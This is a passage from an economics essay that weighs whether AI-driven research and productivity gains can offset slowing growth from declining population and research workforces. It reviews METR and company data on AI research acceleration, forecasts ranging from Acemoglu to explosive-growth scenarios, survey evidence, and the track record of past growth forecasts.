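These equations all assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, and each round depends on the results of the one before.

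Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully be done at once. Better tools raise this limit. A sufficiently accurate simulator, for example, could test many factory layouts at the same time. If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, only later. If it rises more slowly than technology too, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody knows which case applies, because economists have barely studied the question. Past data cannot settle it, because a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint.

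Large numbers of AI researchers may also duplicate one another's work. Copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies can share code and results immediately, and developers could train them to think more differently from one another than human colleagues do.

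Some experiments need the same chips that AI researchers run on, so a company that runs more agents has less computing power left for testing their ideas. Outside computing, the delays are often longer. A trial that measures whether patients survive five years takes at least five years, however quickly the drug was designed. AI could still speed up progress by choosing better candidates for the trial, so that fewer fail. Some fields also lack data. AI learned to predict protein shapes from structures that biologists had measured over decades, and many industries have no comparable archive.

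### How much research does AI do already?

AI systems can work alone on much longer tasks than they could two years ago. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and tracks the length at which a system succeeds half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, on tasks with checkable answers. It doubles about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent under different assumptions about how long people take. The lengths are less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

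Agents complete shorter tasks in everyday research than in METR's tests. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. If success declines smoothly as tasks get longer, the task length at which agents succeeded half the time rose from roughly an hour or a little less in March to a little over two hours in October. That length doubled about every five months, not much slower than in METR's tests, but in October it was only about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

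In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in a real laboratory. He finds that, at a stricter standard of 80 percent success, the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. A research team can seldom rely on an assistant that fails half the time, so the stricter standard is probably a better guide to which tasks people can hand over completely.

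Success also varies with the kind of work, as one would expect if tasks are complements. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor a model's training, 35 percent of attempts to start a training run and 25 percent of attempts to write the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents remain weak at planning experiments and judging research, and that people often have to correct work that looks finished. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's staff attributed most of the key ideas behind its latest models to people.

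Researchers nonetheless value the agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, a team with agents would produce about 1.7 times as much as the same team without them. Research effort growing at 3 percent a year would take about 17 years to increase that much. But the estimate applies only to AI research, and opinions are weak evidence about output.

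An independent estimate for Anthropic is close to that figure. METR examined the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives the main results. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, so AI use alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR puts little weight on informal polls in which employees said they worked up to 12 times as fast.

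This is the best available evidence that AI has raised effective research in a whole organisation, but outsiders can hardly check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts on the grounds that the details might help others speed up too. The index may also exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

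In mathematics, AI has gone beyond assisting. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, along with a computer-checked version. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The following month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the least total weight. The method runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices, a combination researchers had sought for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI"; they verified the result and made it simpler and clearer. In these cases, AI supplied the ideas and people did the checking, the reverse of what OpenAI's staff said about their own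 research.

### Do checkable answers carry over to productivity?

Mathematics avoids most of the bottlenecks. A proof needs no laboratory, thousands of attempts can run at once, and a computer can often check them. AI training also favours such problems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but not for choosing a good new research direction. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

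A great discovery may also add little to productivity. Earlier methods for finding minimum spanning trees were already nearly as fast as the new one, so a company planning a cable network will save almost nothing by switching. The Unique Games proof mainly shows which better methods programmers should stop looking for. Abstract results sometimes become valuable decades later, but they do not raise TFP until firms use them.

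Evidence from the natural sciences is mixed. In data on papers from 1980 to 2025, reviewed in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. The most productive scientists may have adopted AI first, in which case the threefold difference overstates its effect. If researchers with similar tools also crowd into the same data-rich subjects, some of the additional papers repeat each other's work.

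After the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins whose structure was already available. In drug development, AI helped most with moderately novel drugs, and in firms that knew enough about the field to recognise false leads. A model in which tasks are complementary predicts this, because easily generated suggestions are worth more to people who are good at testing them.

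Bazzichi and colleagues also show how faster invention could change what firms try to invent. In their model, a modest amount of AI encourages firms to combine ideas from distant fields. With more AI, rivals replace each invention sooner, so a risky project has less time to pay for itself, and firms may turn to smaller improvements. Ideas can still accumulate faster because inventions arrive more often, but growth slows in some simulations.

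If AI succeeded in only a few fields, it would make up for only a few years of lost growth in the number of researchers. Suppose AI doubled research output in the fields where answers are easy to check, and those fields made up a tenth of all research. Effective research would rise by 10 percent, about as much as it would in three years at 3 percent annual growth. With a γ of one third, income per person would eventually be about 3 percent higher.

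## How much faster growth do AI forecasts expect, and is any visible yet?

AI forecasts range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra economic growth a year to total growth of 30 percent a year or more. In the lowest forecasts, AI only makes existing tasks cheaper, while in the highest, machines do nearly all the work, including research.

### When AI makes existing work cheaper

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, used a formula known as Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.1 percent. In 2024 he assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, that this would save 27 percent of the labour cost, and that labour makes up 57 percent of costs. The gain over ten years is

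0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7 percent

or about 0.07 percentage points a year, the figure that Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, give for him. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes Acemoglu's view that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from the tasks that current AI models are meant to perform.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same formula and gets 20 percent over ten years, 28 times as much. It keeps the 20 percent of tasks and the 57 percent labour share but changes the other two numbers. It argues that firms will use AI for all the affected tasks, rather than 23 percent of them, because running the models costs so little compared with professional wages. In experiments with consultants, analysts and managers, newer models also saved more time than older ones, and extending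 that trend for ten years makes workers 175 percent more productive at those tasks.

The second change overstates the gain. Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes, and a worker who becomes 175 percent more productive at a task saves 64 percent of the time it took, not 175 percent. If firms keep the same mix of tasks, the saving is about 7 percent of costs over the decade, or 0.7 points a year. That is still ten times Acemoglu's figure, and most of the difference comes from assuming that every affected task is worth automating.

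Most other forecasts of this type fall between the two. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's method with an adoption timetable based on earlier technologies. It projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. OECD economists expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries where it affects the most work. According to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would add 1.5 points a year in the United States, but only over the ten years after adoption became widespread.

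Forecasts differ on what happens when AI improves some industries more than others. In an earlier OECD study, the industries that benefit least hold back average growth, because their services become relatively expensive and take up more of people's spending. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model, industries that use a lot of AI instead become a larger part of the economy, which permanently raises annual growth by 0.04 percentage points. The history of computers favours the OECD's version, because computers became far cheaper without taking over a large share of the economy.

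### When AI also does research

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They expect the gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for such automation, but it also includes "weak links" that hold growth back until machines can do almost everything.

Their forecast for the next few years is nonetheless low. Coey quotes them as finding that AI will make output 4 percent higher by 2040, which adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth a year, and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, describes this as a 75-year delay in its summary of their talk. AI does far more in this model than in the OECD's, but it adds less to growth before 2040. Extra machine output is worth little while people still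 do many essential tasks, and faster research takes decades to build up the stock of ideas.

The result depends heavily on how fast machines improve. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, machines everywhere improve at the pace of Moore's Law, and economic growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. With the same weak links, then, the gain could be barely noticeable or large enough for the economy to double in less than six years. According to the Conversable Economist, Jones expects the effect to be modest for a decade or two, even though he accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly.

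### When machines replace most workers

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because he thinks machines will take over the remaining tasks much sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. At that rate the economy would double every two years and eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu see roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They list regulation and physical limits among the things that could prevent such growth.

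Erdil and Besiroglu also helped to build GATE, a model from Epoch AI in which investment in chips determines how many tasks AI can do, and the resulting output pays for more chips. Its equation for ideas is semi-endogenous, like Jones's. Users choose the settings, so GATE produces scenarios rather than a single forecast. Anton Korinek has modelled an economy in which AI can do essentially all human work. In his model, productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse.

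People in the AI industry do not always go that far. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports a scenario that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called outlandish. Reaching $44 trillion by 2030 from about $31 trillion now would take growth of 7 to 9 percent a year, possibly including inflation. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether US output per person will rise by at least 15 percent, more than seven times the historical average, in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a 20 percent chance.

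The table orders the forecasts by how much AI does. The first six rows show what AI adds to growth, and the last two show total growth.

| Forecast | Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | ten years from 2024 | +0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | TFP and GDP | to 2035 | +0.15 points |
| OECD | output per hour | ten years | +0.4 to 1.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs | output per hour | ten years after wide adoption | +1.5 points |
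| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | productivity | ten years | +1.8 points |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower case | output | to 2040 | +0.3 points |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case | output | in 2040 | 13 percent |
| Bayesian Investor | output | by 2040 | at least 30 percent |

### What do economists and forecasters expect?

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Everyone forecast average US GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, once taking everything into account and again assuming "rapid" AI progress, meaning that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median forecasts.

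| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

The economists forecast GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, close to the 2.4 percent of 2021–2025. Because the US population will by then be growing by only about 0.1 percent a year, their forecast implies that output per person will grow by 2.4 percent a year, faster than the 2 percent of the past 150 years and eight times Jones's long-run rate. Two official projections put GDP growth in the same years at only 1.3 and 1.6 percent. Some of the economists may have started from the familiar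 GDP growth rate and made too little allowance for slower population growth. But they also seem to expect faster technological progress, because their median forecast for TFP growth rises from about 1.0 percent now to 1.5 percent.

Even rapid AI progress adds only one percentage point to the economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s, though that is enough to make the economy 25 percent larger by 2050. Their most common reason for caution is that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mention energy and chip shortages, ageing and trade wars. They are much less sure of their forecasts in this scenario. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual ranges and found a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4 percent.

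People in the survey who were told to assume the same AI progress still disagreed about growth, and this accounted for more of the disagreement about long-run growth than their different expectations of AI did. The survey therefore gives little support to a common explanation, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts forward, that forecasts differ because AI researchers expect machines as capable as people and most economists do not.

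The economists' expectations of AI itself already look too low. They gave a 39 percent chance to a "slow" scenario in which AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. By November 2026, the best models could complete half of METR's checkable tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours. Freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, but the slow scenario was meant for four years later. Giving that scenario less weight would raise the economists' growth forecast only slightly, by their own numbers.

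The survey's main weakness is its sample. The survey took about eight hours, and only 3 percent of invited experts completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those who did not. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and region, but people willing to answer questions about AI for that long may differ from their colleagues in other ways. According to EconoTimes, a later survey by the same institute found that about four in five people in each group expected little visible change by the end of 2030.

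### Could AI gains hide a slowdown?

Most of the forecasts for the next decade describe a level effect, meaning that AI raises productivity to a higher level rather than permanently speeding up its growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, for example, expect this from generative AI, which produces text, images and code. They add that its contribution to growth each year depends on how quickly the economy reaches the higher level.

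A temporary gain of this kind can hide an underlying slowdown. Suppose output per hour has been growing by 1.6 percent a year, and that without AI, growth would drop to 1.1 percent as schooling levels off and to 0.9 percent a decade later as research slows. If AI raises output per hour by a total of 5 percent over the first decade, near the low end of the OECD's range, growth would stay at about 1.6 percent a year for that decade and then fall to 0.9 percent.

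| Period | Underlying growth | Added by AI | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.6 percent | 0 | 1.6 percent |
| First decade | 1.1 percent | 0.5 points | 1.6 percent |
| Second decade | 0.9 percent | 0 | 0.9 percent |

For the first decade, an economist looking at the growth rate would conclude that nothing had changed. Growth then falls by almost half, even though AI works as well as ever and the 5 percent gain remains. After 20 years, output per hour is 28 percent higher than at the start, compared with 37 percent if growth had stayed at 1.6 percent.

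A larger gain would hide the slowdown even better. If AI added 20 percent in the first decade, measured growth would rise to about 2.9 percent before falling to 0.9 percent, and people would probably mistake the temporary rise for a lasting one.

The trustees assume that output per hour will grow by 1.63 percent a year until 2100, but the temporary boost from AI that the Social Security Administration has in mind could support that rate for only a decade. Without gains from education, growth would be 1.2 percent a year. To make up the difference from 2032 to 2100, AI would have to raise output per hour to a third above what it would otherwise be. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate of AI's effect by 2075 is about a ninth of that.

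AI that speeds up research would raise growth for longer. Baily and colleagues think generative AI may be an "invention in the method of inventing", as the microscope was. But a one-time improvement in research methods would also raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate.

### What has AI added to GDP so far?

AI can raise GDP before it makes workers more productive, because building data centres counts towards GDP. Investment in computers and software was 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth, according to the Harvard economist Jason Furman (Fortune, 2025). Furman cautioned that the economy would have grown without the boom too, partly because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower.

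The figure also did not subtract imports. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so when an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000 and GDP does not change. After subtracting imports, Goldman Sachs economists concluded that AI investment made "basically zero" difference to US growth in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

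Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, has since made a more careful estimate, using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare actual investment with a scenario in which data-centre spending stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. About three quarters of this extra spending went on imports, and the investment boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Shareholders also spend more when their shares rise, and including the effect of the stock-market boom brings the total to 0.6 percent, or about a quarter of a percentage point a year since mid-2024.

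This is very weak evidence about long-run growth, because Furman's estimate measures only the additional demand and deliberately leaves out any effect of AI on productivity. Higher interest rates have already offset some of that demand by discouraging investment in areas such as housing. If the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth in his model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the next.

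The boom may continue for years. A paper described in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) projects that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. But spending adds to GDP growth only while it is rising, so its contribution would stop if spending levelled off, even at a very high share of GDP.

### Has AI raised productivity?

Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". Economists at the Federal Reserve are more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most of the rise in US productivity growth since the pandemic came before generative AI was in wide use. They judge AI's effect on total productivity to be small so far, though they expect it to become large. Another Federal Reserve study (July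 2026) noted that financial markets react strongly to news about AI, while the figures for output and jobs show few signs of a broad transformation.

Companies report larger productivity gains from AI than the national figures show. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at American firms and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives believed AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller. Both may be right if the benefits take time to reach sales and profits. People also tend to overrate tools they like, as some of Anthropic's employees seem to have done.

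The executives attributed their gains mainly to new products and higher demand, and less to lower costs. Acemoglu's method counts only cost savings on existing tasks, so it would leave out much of these gains. But when a firm wins customers from its competitors with a better product, its sales rise by more than the economy's output does.

### Does adoption set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform the economy but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators change how they work. They want to find out which of these delays society can safely shorten, perhaps by testing more drugs in computer simulations. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which were also transformative,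 in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*.

Annual growth depends heavily on how fast AI is adopted, even if the eventual gain is the same. If AI raises output per hour by 20 percent over ten years, it adds 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, which would be an obvious boom. Over 40 years, the same gain adds less than 0.5 points a year, about enough to replace the growth lost when schooling stops rising. Growth could then look ordinary even if AI were as important as electricity.

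Most firms make little or no use of the AI systems already available, which is good evidence that adoption is the limit at present. It is less clear that this will last. A firm has to reorganise its work to get the most from a tool, but a system that can do a whole job may fit into an existing firm more easily, as a new employee does. New companies can also build their work around AI from the start, although slower population growth reduces the number of new companies. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is close to doing whole jobs that involve open-ended work. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

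Another reply is that productivity has already improved but official statistics have not caught up. The US national accounts have no line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), two economists at the agency that compiles the accounts, compared industries instead in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI makes industries more productive and reduces the labour and materials they need, but the results depend on how they set up the model.

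Some gains from AI would never appear in GDP, because statisticians value government services at cost. If AI lets a tax office handle twice as many cases with the same staff, measured output stays the same. Revisions also add uncertainty. In September 2025, statisticians raised their estimates of real GDP for 2021 to 2024 by 0.2 percent, more than one year of the AI gains in the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast.

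Mismeasurement could therefore easily hide an effect as small as the ones that Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model expect, but it is a much weaker explanation for the absence of a boom. At the top of the OECD's range, three years of AI would raise output per hour by 4 percent, which is worth more than $1 trillion a year in a $31 trillion economy. Growth of 13 percent a year would show up in the data within a few months, regardless of how statisticians treated tax offices.

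## How accurate have long-range growth forecasts been?

Economists worried about falling birth rates long before anyone had a theory of how ideas drive growth. In February 1937 John Maynard Keynes gave a lecture on the economic consequences of a declining population, and in December 1938 the Harvard economist Alvin Hansen took up the subject in his presidential address to the American Economic Association. Both feared that too little investment would leave some workers without jobs. Births jumped after the Second World War, and the US economy was five times as large in 1999 as in 1950.

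### Keynes, Hansen and the baby boom

Keynes shared the common view that the world had too many people, according to the Financial Times' *The costs of a declining population* (2020), and The Spectator (1937) remarked on how optimistic parts of his lecture were. But he warned that when the population stopped growing, much of the investment in new houses, waterworks and factories would stop too. That investment puts people's savings to use, so if people went on saving as before, total spending would fall short of what the economy could produce.

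Hansen (1939), in *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth*, estimated that population growth had accounted for about 60 percent of American investment in the late nineteenth century and 40 percent of investment in western Europe. With population growth slowing and the settlement of new land over, investment would have to come from new technology, and he saw no new industry on the scale of the railways or the car.

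Hansen argued that income per person could keep rising as fast as before with a stationary population and only half the usual investment. The danger he saw was unemployment among the workers whom the other half used to employ. Economists call his idea secular stagnation. In a British Academy lecture, O'Rourke distinguishes it from the fear that technological progress is slowing, and calls it at least as much a policy prescription as a prediction. Jones's slowdown, by contrast, could happen at full employment.

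The population forecast failed first. The United States gained 16 million people in the 1920s and about half as many in the 1930s. The best forecasts Hansen could find implied a gain of about 5 million in the 1940s, but the actual gain was 19 million.

He was also too gloomy about technology. According to Gordon's chapter in Lindsey's volume, output per hour grew 2.7 percent a year between 1928 and 1941, more than twice the rate of 2004–2014. In 1938 the economy's productive capacity was growing at a healthy rate, but output was roughly a fifth below capacity.

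The fear of stagnation persisted after the Depression. Fogel (2005), in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth After World War II*, recalls that the end of the war released about 21 million soldiers and defence workers into a labour market of 60 million. The recession of 1945 lasted eight months, and by 1953 unemployment was below 3 percent. Economists nevertheless published almost as many articles on secular stagnation in the 1950s as in the 1940s.

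The post-war boom is weak evidence against forecasts of stagnation from low birth rates, because population growth did not stop. Hansen's followers could also point out that the government was much larger after the war than before it, as they had recommended. Fogel has a partial answer to the second point, which is that the boom began just as the government was cutting its wartime spending.

The episode is even weaker evidence about semi-endogenous theory, which explains growth by a different mechanism. That theory would have predicted the decades of good growth that followed, because there were more people and far more researchers. But the failure does count against the modern forecasts' shared premise about births. Keynes considered population one of the few things about the future that economists could foresee, and his population forecast was wrong within ten years.

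The evidence that low fertility will persist is better now than it was in the 1930s. Couples then were postponing children during a depression, whereas today's low fertility also shows in the number of children women have over their lifetimes. Even if there were a surprise baby boom in 2030, those children would not become researchers until the 2050s, so forecasters can already count most of the people who could do research over the next 25 years.

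Fogel believes that economists are habitually too pessimistic. He repeats a story from Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, about economists in 1850 and again around 1900 who thought the progress of recent decades was too great to continue. But some of Fogel's examples are forecasts that proved too optimistic. In the 1960s and 1970s people made a game of guessing when Soviet incomes would overtake American ones, and in the 1980s they did the same for Japan. Around 2000 Fogel forecast that China would be buying 45 million cars a year by 2025, and a few years later he worried that this was too low, but China bought fewer than 30 million.

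His last prediction was that economists meeting in 2024 would look back and see how pessimistic they had been in 2004. They had instead been too optimistic about American productivity, whose growth slowed at about that time. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, notes that typical forecasts from before the 2008 crisis were well above his own.

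### How have the modern slowdown forecasts done?

The Social Security Administration reports that output per hour in the whole US economy grew by 1.20 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 and by an estimated 1.80 percent a year between 2019 and 2025, which averages 1.40 percent over the 18 years. Forecasts made in the middle of the slow period therefore look accurate or inaccurate depending on the years used to judge them.

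The table compares the forecasts with the closest matching data. The actual figure for output per person is calculated by assuming population growth of about 0.7 percent a year.

| Forecast | Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon, 2007–2032 | output per person | 0.9 percent | about 1.25 percent (2007–2025) |
| Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels, 2012–2022 | potential GDP | 1.75 percent | about 2.4 percent for actual GDP |
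| Fernald and co-authors in 2015, long run | output per hour | 1.6 percent | 1.80 percent (2019–2025) |
| Fernald in 2016, 7 to 10 years ahead | output per hour | 1.06 percent | 1.80 percent (2019–2025) |

All four forecasts were too low. But Gordon came closer than a forecast of the historical 2 percent, which would have been about 0.75 percentage points too high. He correctly predicted that growth per person would fall well below its old average, but he overestimated the decline. For his 25-year forecast to come true, output per person would now have to stop growing until 2032.

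One reason is that he expected the share of the population in the labour force to keep falling by about 0.4 percent a year as the baby boomers retired. Instead, the labour force grew about as fast as the population between 2019 and 2025, at 0.7 percent a year. High immigration in the early 2020s helped, because immigrants are more likely than other residents to be of working age.

The forecast by Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels is harder to assess because it concerns potential rather than actual GDP. Actual GDP grew faster than even their optimistic case of 2.20 percent. But unemployment also fell from 8.1 to 3.6 percent over those ten years, and putting idle people back to work raises actual GDP without raising potential. By a rule of thumb in Fernald's chapter of Lindsey's volume, output is 2 percent higher for each point that unemployment is lower. Removing that effect leaves growth of about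 1.5 percent, slightly below their pessimistic case of 1.56. This adjustment probably goes too far, since unemployment of 3.6 percent is unusually low, so potential growth may well have been close to their forecast.

Their reason for expecting a slowdown has held up less well so far. They expected growth in the education and experience of the workforce to drop to 0.09 percent a year. In Fernald's data for the business sector, it was still 0.31 percent a year in 2010–2015, even though firms were rehiring less-skilled workers they had laid off in the recession. The forecast and these data overlap for only three years, but the rise in education seems to have slowed more gradually than they expected.

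In 2014 and 2015, Fernald expected output per hour to grow by about 1.6 percent a year. In 2016 he lowered this to 1.06 percent, taking the slow years of 1973–95 as his guide and allowing for smaller gains from education. Even the lower forecast assumed that growth would pick up from its average of 0.47 percent a year since 2010. His earlier forecast was closer to what followed. He was almost exactly right about growth in total hours worked, forecasting 0.55 percent a year against an actual 0.5 or 0.6, so the error came from productivity.

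He also cited a statistical model by James Kahn and Robert Rich in which productivity growth outside farming switches between a fast state of about 3 percent and a slow state of about 1¼ percent. In 2016 the model assigned a very high probability to the slow state. According to Social Security Administration figures, productivity in that sector grew 2.13 percent a year between 2019 and 2024, which is almost exactly halfway between the two states.

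Recent growth may make the optimistic forecasts look more accurate than they are. The trustees estimate that GDP was 0.8 percent above its sustainable level in late 2025, which could account for at most 0.13 percentage points of annual growth since 2019. The period also includes the pandemic and its aftermath. Growth of 1.8 percent would be strong evidence against Fernald's 2016 forecast if it continued well beyond these six years.

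### Why Jones's projection has no score yet

Jones gave no date for his forecast of 0.3 percent growth, and not all of its conditions have been met. US labour force growth has already fallen below the 1 percent he assumed. But research employment is still rising faster than total employment in most rich countries, and the forecast applies only once that stops.

Even if the research share had stopped rising ten years ago, the slowdown would barely show in the data. In his model, the growth of ideas falls from 1.00 to 0.84 percent a year over the first decade. Measured productivity growth rose by 0.6 points between the two latest periods, and economists still disagree about why.

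In the late 1990s Jones wrote "The Upcoming Slowdown in U.S. Economic Growth". Productivity growth was speeding up at the time, and it slowed around 2004. The slowdown is poor evidence for his semi-endogenous theory, though. Fernald finds that it was concentrated in industries that make information technology or use a lot of it, which suggests that one burst of gains from computers had ended. Jones's theory predicts a slow decline over decades, not a sudden drop in one group of industries.

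### How have the official baselines done?

In Lindsey's volume, Martin Baily and Barry Bosworth describe a 2014 review in which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that its current estimate of potential GDP in 2017 was 7.4 percent lower than the one it had published in 2007. CBO attributed only 1.8 points of this to the recession and the weak recovery, and 4.8 points to having misjudged trends in labour, capital and productivity that were already under way before the crisis.

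The whole revision amounts to nearly 0.8 percentage points of growth a year over ten years. CBO's revised forecast was for GDP to grow by about 2.5 percent a year. Gordon called this "out of touch with reality" at the time and predicted that potential GDP would grow by only 1.4 to 1.6 percent a year over the next few years. GDP has grown by about 2.4 percent a year since 2014, partly because unemployment fell, so CBO's revised forecast has been more accurate than Gordon's.

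The Social Security trustees have changed their productivity assumption very little, and the method behind it can be tested on past data. Suppose that at the end of each business cycle a forecaster had projected that output per hour would keep growing at its average rate since 1969. The table shows how those forecasts would have turned out, using today's data.

| End of cycle | Average since 1969 | Actual growth from then to 2025 |
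|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1.69 percent | 1.60 percent |
| 1990 | 1.54 percent | 1.67 percent |
| 2001 | 1.64 percent | 1.60 percent |
| 2007 | 1.73 percent | 1.40 percent |
| 2019 | 1.60 percent | 1.80 percent |

The method's forecasts missed by about 0.16 percentage points on average, some too high and others too low. Over periods of 24 years or more, it never missed by much more than 0.1 points, a better record than any of the slowdown forecasters can show. It did badly after 2007, when the trustees assumed 1.7 percent.

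The test is weaker evidence than it appears, because the periods overlap and most of the successes come from a single half-century. The labour force and the number of researchers grew throughout that half-century, so the method could fail when they stop growing.

Since 2019 the trustees have assumed growth of 1.63 percent, which is 0.17 percentage points below actual growth so far. The 1.55 percent their outside experts recommended would have been less accurate.

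The trustees' forecasts of births have been much worse, and always too high. As late as 2023, the trustees assumed that the total fertility rate would settle at 2.0 children per woman. They then cut the assumption to 1.9, and in 2026 to 1.75, which is still above the current rate.

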